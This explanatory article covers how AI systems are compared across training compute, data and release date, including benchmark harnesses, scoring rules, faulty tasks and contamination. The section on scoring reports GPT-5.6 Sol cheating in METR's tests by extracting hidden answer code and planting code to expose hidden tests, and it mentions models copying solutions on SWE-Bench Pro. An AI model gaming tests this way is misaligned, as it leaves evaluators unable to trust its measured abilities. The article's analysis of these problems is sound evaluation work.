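# How to compare AI systems' capability across training compute, data and release date

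## What a comparison between AI systems has to fix

An AI capability chart plots systems' scores on a test against their release dates, the amount of computing used to train them, or the amount of data they learned from. Researchers use these charts to judge how fast the field is progressing, and companies and governments use them to plan. Most systems on recent charts are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write their own text, which can include computer code or commands to other software.

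Two AI systems on the same chart almost never differ in only one respect. This year's model has usually been trained with more compute than last year's, on different data and with newer methods. Its testers may also have run it with better supporting software and let it work longer on each problem. If it scores higher, the score alone doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small puzzle games that come without instructions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a widely repeated comparison put its score at 99.9% and that of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two models had played with different software around them. With the kind of set-up used for Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*,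 the results page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. Matching the set-up therefore removes 37 of the 92 points between the two scores. The other 55 look like a real difference between the models, but its cause is an open question. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on several stages of training at once.

Access to a company's internal records can help explain why its AI systems are improving, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to information about training and computing, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible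 range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but considered that figure very uncertain. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

### How developers make and use a language model

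A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares to knobs. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are about the size of a word or part of one. Four tokens cover roughly three English words.

Training begins with pre-training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more likely. By repeating this over trillions of tokens, the model learns a broad range of information and patterns. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

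Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check rewards good attempts, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming because a program can verify the answer. Reinforcement learning also helps produce reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer.

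Inference is the use of a model after training. Every token the model reads or writes takes more computing, so a reasoning model that works through a problem for thousands of tokens costs more to run than one that answers straight away, and often does better. Two scores from the same model can therefore differ because one tester let it use more tokens. Bengio and colleagues write that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A chart that records only a model's size or its pre-training leaves out some of the sources of these gains.

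Comparisons also have to account for distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger and usually larger one, the teacher. The student can end up far more capable than its own training compute would suggest, because it also benefits from the compute used to train the teacher.

To test a model, evaluators need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They usually also need a harness (also called a scaffold), which is the software that passes the model its inputs, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions. A model that can only output text needs a harness to edit a file or move a piece in a game.

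### Counting the computing in a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Developers seldom need to count the operations one by one, because a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations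 per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained at the AI laboratory DeepMind and described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). A single NVIDIA RTX 3090, the high-end graphics card that Our World in Data uses for scale, would need more than 500 years at full capacity to train it.

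The approximation leaves out some operations, mainly some of those that relate each token to the others in the text. This makes little difference for large models processing passages of moderate length. Hoffmann and colleagues compared 6ND with a detailed count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the detailed count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. Differences in the parameter or token counts used can cause a bigger discrepancy. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Chinchilla at 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10²³ only because it uses a token count of 1.34 trillion instead of 1.4 trillion.

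Errors of this size hardly show on a chart that spans many powers of ten, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses the formula. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N should be the number of parameters used per token. The formula describes ordinary training on a body of text, and people disagree about whether C should also include reinforcement learning or the training of a teacher model.

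### Three axes and three questions

People plot scores against release date to find out how fast the best available systems are improving, whatever the reason. They plot them against training compute to find out how much scores improve with more compute, and against training data to find out how much a system learns from a given amount of data.

Two models trained with the same compute can differ in capability if they divide it differently between parameters and data. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

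On a chart by release date, Chinchilla looks like ordinary progress, with a newer model beating an older one. On a chart by training compute, the two models sit at nearly the same place on the horizontal axis, so a larger computing budget cannot explain the improvement. The better division of that budget between model size and training data probably does, although Chinchilla also had a slightly better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters).

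The comparison is less favorable to Chinchilla on data. It scored higher than Gopher after training on far more text, which is no evidence that it learned more from each token. Gopher may even have learned more per token, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that larger models reach a given level of performance with less data. A developer short of compute would therefore want Chinchilla's training recipe, but one short of text might not.

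### The conditions behind a score

Before anyone can put a score on any of these axes, somebody has to produce it, and the result depends on more than the model. In shorthand:

score = f(system, tasks, observations, actions, inference budget)

The system here is the trained model. The other four terms are choices that the evaluator makes, sometimes without noticing.

| Condition | What it covers |
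|---|---|
| Tasks | Which problems the test contains, in what proportions, and the rule that turns answers into a score |
| Observations | The wording of the prompt, the form in which the problem arrives, and how much of its earlier work the model can still see |
| Actions | The tools the model may use, whether it can run code or search the web, and the machine on which its actions take effect |
| Inference budget | What the model may spend on a task in tokens, attempts, time or money |

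A fair comparison fixes these four conditions for every system, or else reports them, so that a reader can see where they differ.

The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. Chinchilla beat Gopher comfortably on average, but it scored 32% on the college mathematics part of MMLU, compared with Gopher's 37%, and it also scored lower in econometrics and formal logic. A benchmark of only those three subjects would have ranked Gopher, the older model, higher.

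Observations can matter just as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without changing the model's parameters. Under the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every move, and older moves dropped out of view as the game went on. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the discarded history with summaries. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with the improvement.

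The harness also affects what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in its essay *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by up to 11%. The score of Kimi K2 Thinking, another reasoning model, moved by up to 15%. The computer running the test can also affect the result. In an engineering post on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic explains that a strict memory limit can kill a run over a momentary spike in memory use when the attempt would otherwise have succeeded.

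The effect of an inference budget can depend on the harness. In the ARC Prize results, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness. With the harness that preserves its reasoning between moves, the same change increased the score from 98.0% to 98.6%, where it had almost no room left to rise. More effort didn't always help, since Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness with reasoning effort set to none, twice its result at low effort. Subtracting a standard allowance for the harness or budget therefore can't make scores from different conditions comparable, and someone has to run the test again under matching conditions.

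Some test conditions have little effect on scores. Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be chance with so few questions. But an evaluator has to vary a condition to learn that it is harmless, and report it so that readers can judge. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a published score of 65% on the same benchmark, while Epoch AI measured about 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings, and says the exact cause is hard to find because testers often don't report the prompt and the randomness setting.

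A comparison may also need to specify exactly which system was tested. Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that some returned empty or cut-off answers. These counted as failures, so the score partly reflected the hosting. A finished product such as ChatGPT combines a model with its own harness, and an evaluator who cannot separate the two has to report them together.

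Evaluators also have to decide what "the same conditions" means. Using identical software for every model makes the comparison between models cleaner, but it may handicap a model whose developer trained it to work with particular kinds of memory or tools. Using the software best suited to each model is closer to what customers get, but the result then also reflects the developer's engineering. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with separate labels, which seems right because they measure different things.

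These conditions also apply to the two summary measures that appear most often on charts of AI progress. METR introduced the first, time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. The second, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is Epoch AI's single score for each model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks.

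METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon does not measure how long the model itself worked, and that the tests behind it limit tokens and time. For the ECI, Epoch AI uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and hosting company. That suits an estimate of what a model can do at its best, but two models with equal ECI scores may have needed very different budgets to reach them.

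## Which tasks are set, and how answers are scored

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample from a task distribution, which is all the tasks its designers want the score to represent, weighted by kind. These might be all the repairs programmers make to software, or all the errands people give an assistant. Designers can't test a model on every one, so they pick a few hundred and use the share it gets right to estimate how it would do on the rest.

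Test makers' choice of tasks depends a good deal on what they can collect and mark cheaply. The 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified all use the programming language Python. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from the company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. Writing poor Go, one of the added languages, may lower a model's score a lot on SWE-Bench Pro but doesn't affect its score on SWE-bench Verified.

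### How the mix of tasks decides a ranking

An overall score is a weighted average:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the success rate on one kind of task and w₁ is that kind's share of the test, and so on for the other kinds. The shares add up to 1. Most benchmarks count every task once, so each kind's share depends on how many tasks of that kind the designers happened to include.

In a hypothetical comparison, system A solves 80% of coding tasks and 50% of office tasks, while system B solves 60% and 65% of the same tasks, respectively.

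| Share of coding tasks in the test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59.0% | 63.5% |
| 43% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 60% | 68.0% | 62.0% |

A leads B by 20 points in coding and trails by 15 in office work, so their ranking depends on how much of the test is coding. B wins when coding makes up 30% of the test and office work the rest, and A wins when coding makes up 60%. If s is coding's share, they tie when 20s = 15(1 − s), so s = 3/7, or about 43%.

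A software company should care about the bottom row, and an insurer's back office should care about the top row. If an evaluator publishes a score for each kind of task, which takes almost no extra work, both can apply their own weights. A single average hides the choice of weights. It can also move when a new edition of the benchmark changes the mix of tasks, and on a chart that looks just like progress or decline.

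Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* counts 170 tasks in METR's original time-horizon suite, of which 66 take a person 30 seconds or less and only a handful take eight hours or more. The easy tasks would dominate a plain average of scores. METR avoids this by fitting a curve of success against the time a human needs and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. However, the estimate for a strong model then depends on a few long tasks.

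### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Broken tasks distort comparisons between strong systems the most. If 80 tasks in a set of 500 are impossible, they hardly matter for a model that solves 100, because it also fails 320 tasks that are possible. For a model that solves 400, the impossible tasks make up 80 of its 100 failures.

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified starts from a real bug report or request that programmers resolved on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the text of the request and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check whether the change fixes the fault and whether anything else has broken. If any test fails, the model fails the whole task. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 of them as the Verified set.

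The screening missed many faulty tasks. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them.

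Most of the faults were tests that required more than the task description did. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details specific to the original programmer's solution. For example, one set of tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. One human repair had fixed three issues, and the benchmark described only one but tested for all three.

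OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. It still implies about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. If no honest solution could pass those, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the record was already 81%.

Some models also passed tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was repairing.

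This is contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. To look for more of it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns. All three produced details that could only have come from their training data. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given little more than a task's identifying number, reproduced parts of the description and the repair, including the line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

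Recitation like this proves exposure, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added, and the audit gives no estimate. The two defects also make each other worse. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` passes a test that an equally skilled model that hasn't memorized it fails, so part of the gap between two scores may come from differences in training data. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

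That recommendation lasted until July 2026. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final call, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the set). Human engineers, five per task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). A separate audit, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This figure may be lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes.

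OpenAI's figures imply that the best model passed many broken tasks. Its pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so it passed at least 105 broken ones even if it solved every sound one. The minimum is 56 if the agents' count is right. Lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), can explain some of these passes. Lucky guesses, memorization or copying could account for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

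Strict tests lower scores and lenient tests raise them, by amounts that vary between models. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points therefore can't correct old SWE-Bench Pro scores.

### Corrected versions and the price of the remedies

Correcting a benchmark creates another problem, because the corrected version is a different test. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those dates, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) contains 43 problems.

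The two percentages are therefore not strictly comparable, although the missing problems can't explain much of the rise. A score of 97.6% on 43 problems means 42 were solved. If Astra had failed all seven missing problems, it would still have solved 84% of the original 50. The corrections are harder to allow for, since a wrong answer key may have caused a 2025 model's correct answers to be marked wrong. The improvement is certainly very large, but its exact size is unknown.

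Running the best model of July 2025 on the 43 problems would settle the matter. Re-running old systems is the most direct remedy for a changed test. It takes computing time, and some planning because companies retire old models. If the designers have only deleted tasks, anyone who kept the old answers can avoid a new run by re-scoring them on the tasks that remain. If the designers have rewritten a question, the old systems have to be run again.

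Evaluators can keep the tasks private to prevent contamination. This works as long as nobody leaks them, though it doesn't stop a developer from training a model on the same kind of task. It also makes faults harder to find, because outsiders can't check the tasks. A far easier option is to publish the tasks with a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the files out of their training data. But this relies on every developer to apply the filter, and it misses copies and discussions that lack the marker.

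Freshly written tasks avoid old leaks, but they require expert labour. OpenAI describes writing tasks privately and having people grade the answers for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, as resource-intensive. A time-horizon test also needs people to be timed doing each task. Witkin reports that METR paid $50 to $100 an hour for this, plus bonuses. At those rates, having three people each attempt fifty 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours and cost $300,000 to $600,000 before bonuses. New tasks also interrupt the series of comparable scores, since they may be harder or easier than the old ones.

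Auditing is also slow. OpenAI's two audits needed at least 828 separate reviews by engineers for Verified and about 1,430 for Pro. The company thinks AI agents are reducing the work such checks take. Its agents found most of what the engineers found, but they noticed fewer than half as many lenient tests as the engineers did, and those are the faults that inflate a model's score.

### What counts as success

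Even when the tasks are sound, the evaluator has to decide how to score each attempt. Reported scores on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which a model operates ordinary computer programs, include 20.6% when only tasks completed in full count and 72.6% when partial credit is given.

One system could easily produce numbers that far apart. Suppose every task had five steps and a system got each step right 72.6% of the time, independently of the others. With credit for each step it would score 72.6%, but it would complete only 0.726⁵, or 20%, of the tasks. Partial credit is better for tracking early progress, because it shows improvement even when the system completes hardly any tasks. Somebody who wants to hand over a job without checking the result needs to know the share of tasks completed.

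Evaluators can set an even stricter standard by requiring a model to succeed at the same task several times. ShellBench, a benchmark of personal errands, has a model do each task three times under identical conditions. It draws on more than 10 million real interactions with AI agents and includes phishing messages and outdated information. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra did best but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. A system that succeeds 75% of the time would pass three independent runs only 42% of the time. The agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts, for instance by failing to hide a confidential bank token. About 10% of the attempts that got the right result also broke a safety requirement, and evaluators must again decide whether to count those as successes.

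METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced the widest spread. METR detected Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

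| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that pace, the difference between scoring rules equals about a year and a half of progress. The choice of rule also changes Sol's ranking. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be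 far ahead of both.

None of the three rules shows how Sol would have scored if it hadn't cheated. It might have solved some of the tasks properly, so counting every cheat as a failure probably understates its ability. Counting cheats as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

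METR's standard rule is still the sensible default for comparing models, because it at least rewards only work done within the task's limits. But it depends on catching the cheats, so a model that hid its cheating better would score higher. METR also suspects that how often a model cheats depends on the wording of the instructions as well as on the model.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even a sound benchmark with a fair scoring rule may be a poor guide to how well a system does ordinary work. Records from inside AI companies now provide a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

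Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If researchers split their requests evenly between those two, the average would be 56%. With the same agents, it would be 64% if communication made up four-fifths of the requests and 48% if infrastructure did. A benchmark's designers fix its mix of tasks, but here the researchers can change the mix every month. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026)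 reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

These figures also depend on a scoring rule. In an earlier September report under the same main title, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded cases with an uncertain outcome. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would need. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so "success" did not always mean that the agent had worked alone.

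In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such records to argue that benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. He compares company data with benchmarks on the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The company data give about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He derives the benchmark figures from a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The predicted horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. He attributes the gap to selection bias, because evaluators prefer tasks a machine can mark and real work is messier.

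Part of that gap comes from how METR measures human time. METR times generally skilled people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who know their own code. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, the unexplained gap falls to a factor of three or four. The benchmark figure in his ratio is also extrapolated to newer models, so some of the error may come from the rule of thumb.

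Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. OpenAI's figures suggest faster growth at lower success rates. Agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. If success kept falling with task length as it did between October's two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour groups, the length at which agents succeed 23% of the time would have doubled a little more than twice in seven months. That is about as fast as METR's trend. This estimate is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks, and changes in the mix of tasks could make it wrong.

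Both results could be true if even short tasks often fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a vague request. Success rates would then fall only slowly as tasks get longer, and the task length at which systems succeed 80% of the time would be a few minutes and barely change. Naam's figure is more useful to a company that needs reliable work, but it is weaker evidence that the underlying abilities have stopped growing at the pace the benchmarks show.

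Witkin criticizes the benchmark's choice of tasks. All of METR's original tasks can be scored automatically, few penalize a single mistake, and none involves other agents. METR acknowledged this and rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that make real work harder. On the messier half, no model in its 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. The objection is a serious one, and METR has since added more open-ended tasks and found that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. But the 30% ceiling comes from models of early 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for those of late 2026.

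He also doubts the task times, which the chart's vertical axis is based on. METR recruited its human testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and got about three successful timings per task. It paid testers by the hour, so slow workers earned more. But it also offered bonuses for speed, and the fastest tester on a task could earn an extra payment equal to the full hourly rate for the average time the task took.

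How much this matters depends on the pattern of the errors. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would double too, and the rate of growth would stay the same. Naam's factor of ten would also leave the growth rate unchanged, as long as it is constant. But if testers dawdled more on long tasks than on short ones, the chart would exaggerate the growth, because the newer models' horizons depend on the long tasks. Three timings per task are too few to rule that out.

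## What the system sees and what it may do

A system's observation space is everything it receives during a test, and its action space is everything it can do in response. In a written exam, the system reads a question and writes an answer. When a system plays a game or operates a computer, the evaluator has much more to decide about both spaces.

An agent filling in a web form might receive a screenshot, or a structured description that lists each button and text box with its label and position. It might act by clicking on a point on the screen, pressing keys, typing commands or running its own code. The evaluator also decides how fast the agent may act, which matters when the environment can change before it responds, and how much of its history it can see. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so it has only the record of earlier steps that the harness includes in each new request.

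The 2024 OSWorld paper introduced a benchmark of tasks in ordinary computer programs. It compared giving models screenshots with giving them the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that computers provide for blind users' software. OpenAI's GPT-4V did better with both than with the screenshot alone. A click needs exact coordinates, so a model that has picked the right button can still miss it. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating things on a screen, OpenAI reports 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. A structured description would probably prevent more misses for Sol than for Astra, so the gap between their scores could shrink without any change in either model.

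### How ARC-AGI-3 works and how it is scored

The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 show both spaces clearly because the spaces are small. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's launch paper, describes games with a series of levels. Each turn, the player receives a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or several frames when something on the screen moves. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions bring no advantage.

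Each game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. The player can also restart the current level, which counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). Nobody explains the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's launch instructions to models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise covered only the format of the reply.

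The score depends on how many actions people needed. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level, h, is the median number of actions among those who completed it (the higher of the two middle values if the number of people is even). If a system completes the level in a actions, its score for that level is:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that matches the baseline gets 100%, one that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops a single lucky shortcut from inflating the average. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. A game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels completed.

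Suppose a system matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 32%, although it completed four of the five levels.

A score of 100% is well above average human play. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Unfinished levels score zero, and the cap limits how much fast levels can make up for slow ones.

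Only moves in the real game count as actions, including those a player makes just to find out what the keys do. Thinking doesn't count, so a system can try a thousand moves in its own simulation of the game without losing a point, although the computing still costs money. To limit costs, ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had used five times the median human number of actions on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished after that point would earn less than 4%. But a run that stops there also forfeits the later levels, which carry more weight.

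### One move, step by step

In a game where clicking a red switch opens a door, the harness has to handle several steps before the model can click the switch, and the model can get help at each one.

The game sends a frame to the harness, which passes it to the model. ARC Prize's harness sends the frame as text, so the model receives 4,096 cell values where a human tester sees a red square. Another harness might send a picture, or a list of objects with their positions, so that the model would not have to find the switch itself.

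Researchers disagree about how much this translation matters. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on the benchmark. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper denies that perception is the limiting factor, noting that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with the hand-built Duke harness. This shows that the model could handle the frames in that game once it had a suitable strategy. The text format could still lower scores in other games, and in one of them the same model scored 0.0% both with and without the Duke harness.

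The harness next combines the frame with instructions, which can include advice, and a history of earlier turns. For example, OpenAI ran Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode with a message that included advice to follow a project's established conventions and avoid unrelated cleanup. The message resembles one in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI says it did not optimize the message for the benchmark.

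The official ARC-AGI-3 harness that OpenAI examined in July 2026 dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame takes at least 4,096 characters, so no more than 42 frames could fit. People need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so even a model that needed no more would lose the start of that level before finishing it. The model could keep an early discovery, such as what a switch does, only by copying it into later replies.

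The model then works out its move, with or without tools. ARC Prize's own harnesses add no tools, but ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote programs to solve mazes, handle combat and patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. Human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

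Finally, the model replies with the name of an action or a short structured record. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the record for a click gives whole-number x and y coordinates from 0 to 63. The harness carries out the action, and the cycle begins again with a new frame. A harness could give the model more help by accepting a list of moves at once or by taking over routine decisions. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, the controlling software normally restarts a level after a defeat, and the model has instructions not to do so itself.

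A harness can provide so much help that the model becomes unnecessary. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another of its demonstrations, which builds as much human intelligence as possible into the harness, at 95.3%. OpenClaw, a harness with memory and code execution that ARC Prize adapted to the games, scored 5.2%. The entries may use different models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the harness, but access to tools doesn't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entry in its 2026 competition did best with all its extra machinery switched off.

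### Earlier rules for Atari and StarCraft

Researchers had run into the replay problem years earlier with Atari games, a popular test for programs that learn to play from the screen. The emulator behaved identically every time, so a program could do well by memorizing a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions", where the emulator has a fixed chance at each step of repeating the previous command instead of carrying out the new one. This soon throws off a memorized sequence, but a program that responds to the screen can adjust.

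Machado and colleagues also wanted researchers to standardize conditions that varied from paper to paper, such as whether losing a life ends an attempt and how many frames of play a program may learn from. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic too, but ARC Prize guards against replay by scoring models on games it hasn't published.

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, so speed matters. When DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players in matches shown in January 2019, it could see all the visible units on the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. It averaged fewer actions per minute than they did, but it could issue very fast and precise bursts of commands during a fight. A version that had to manage the camera then lost a live game to one of the same professionals.

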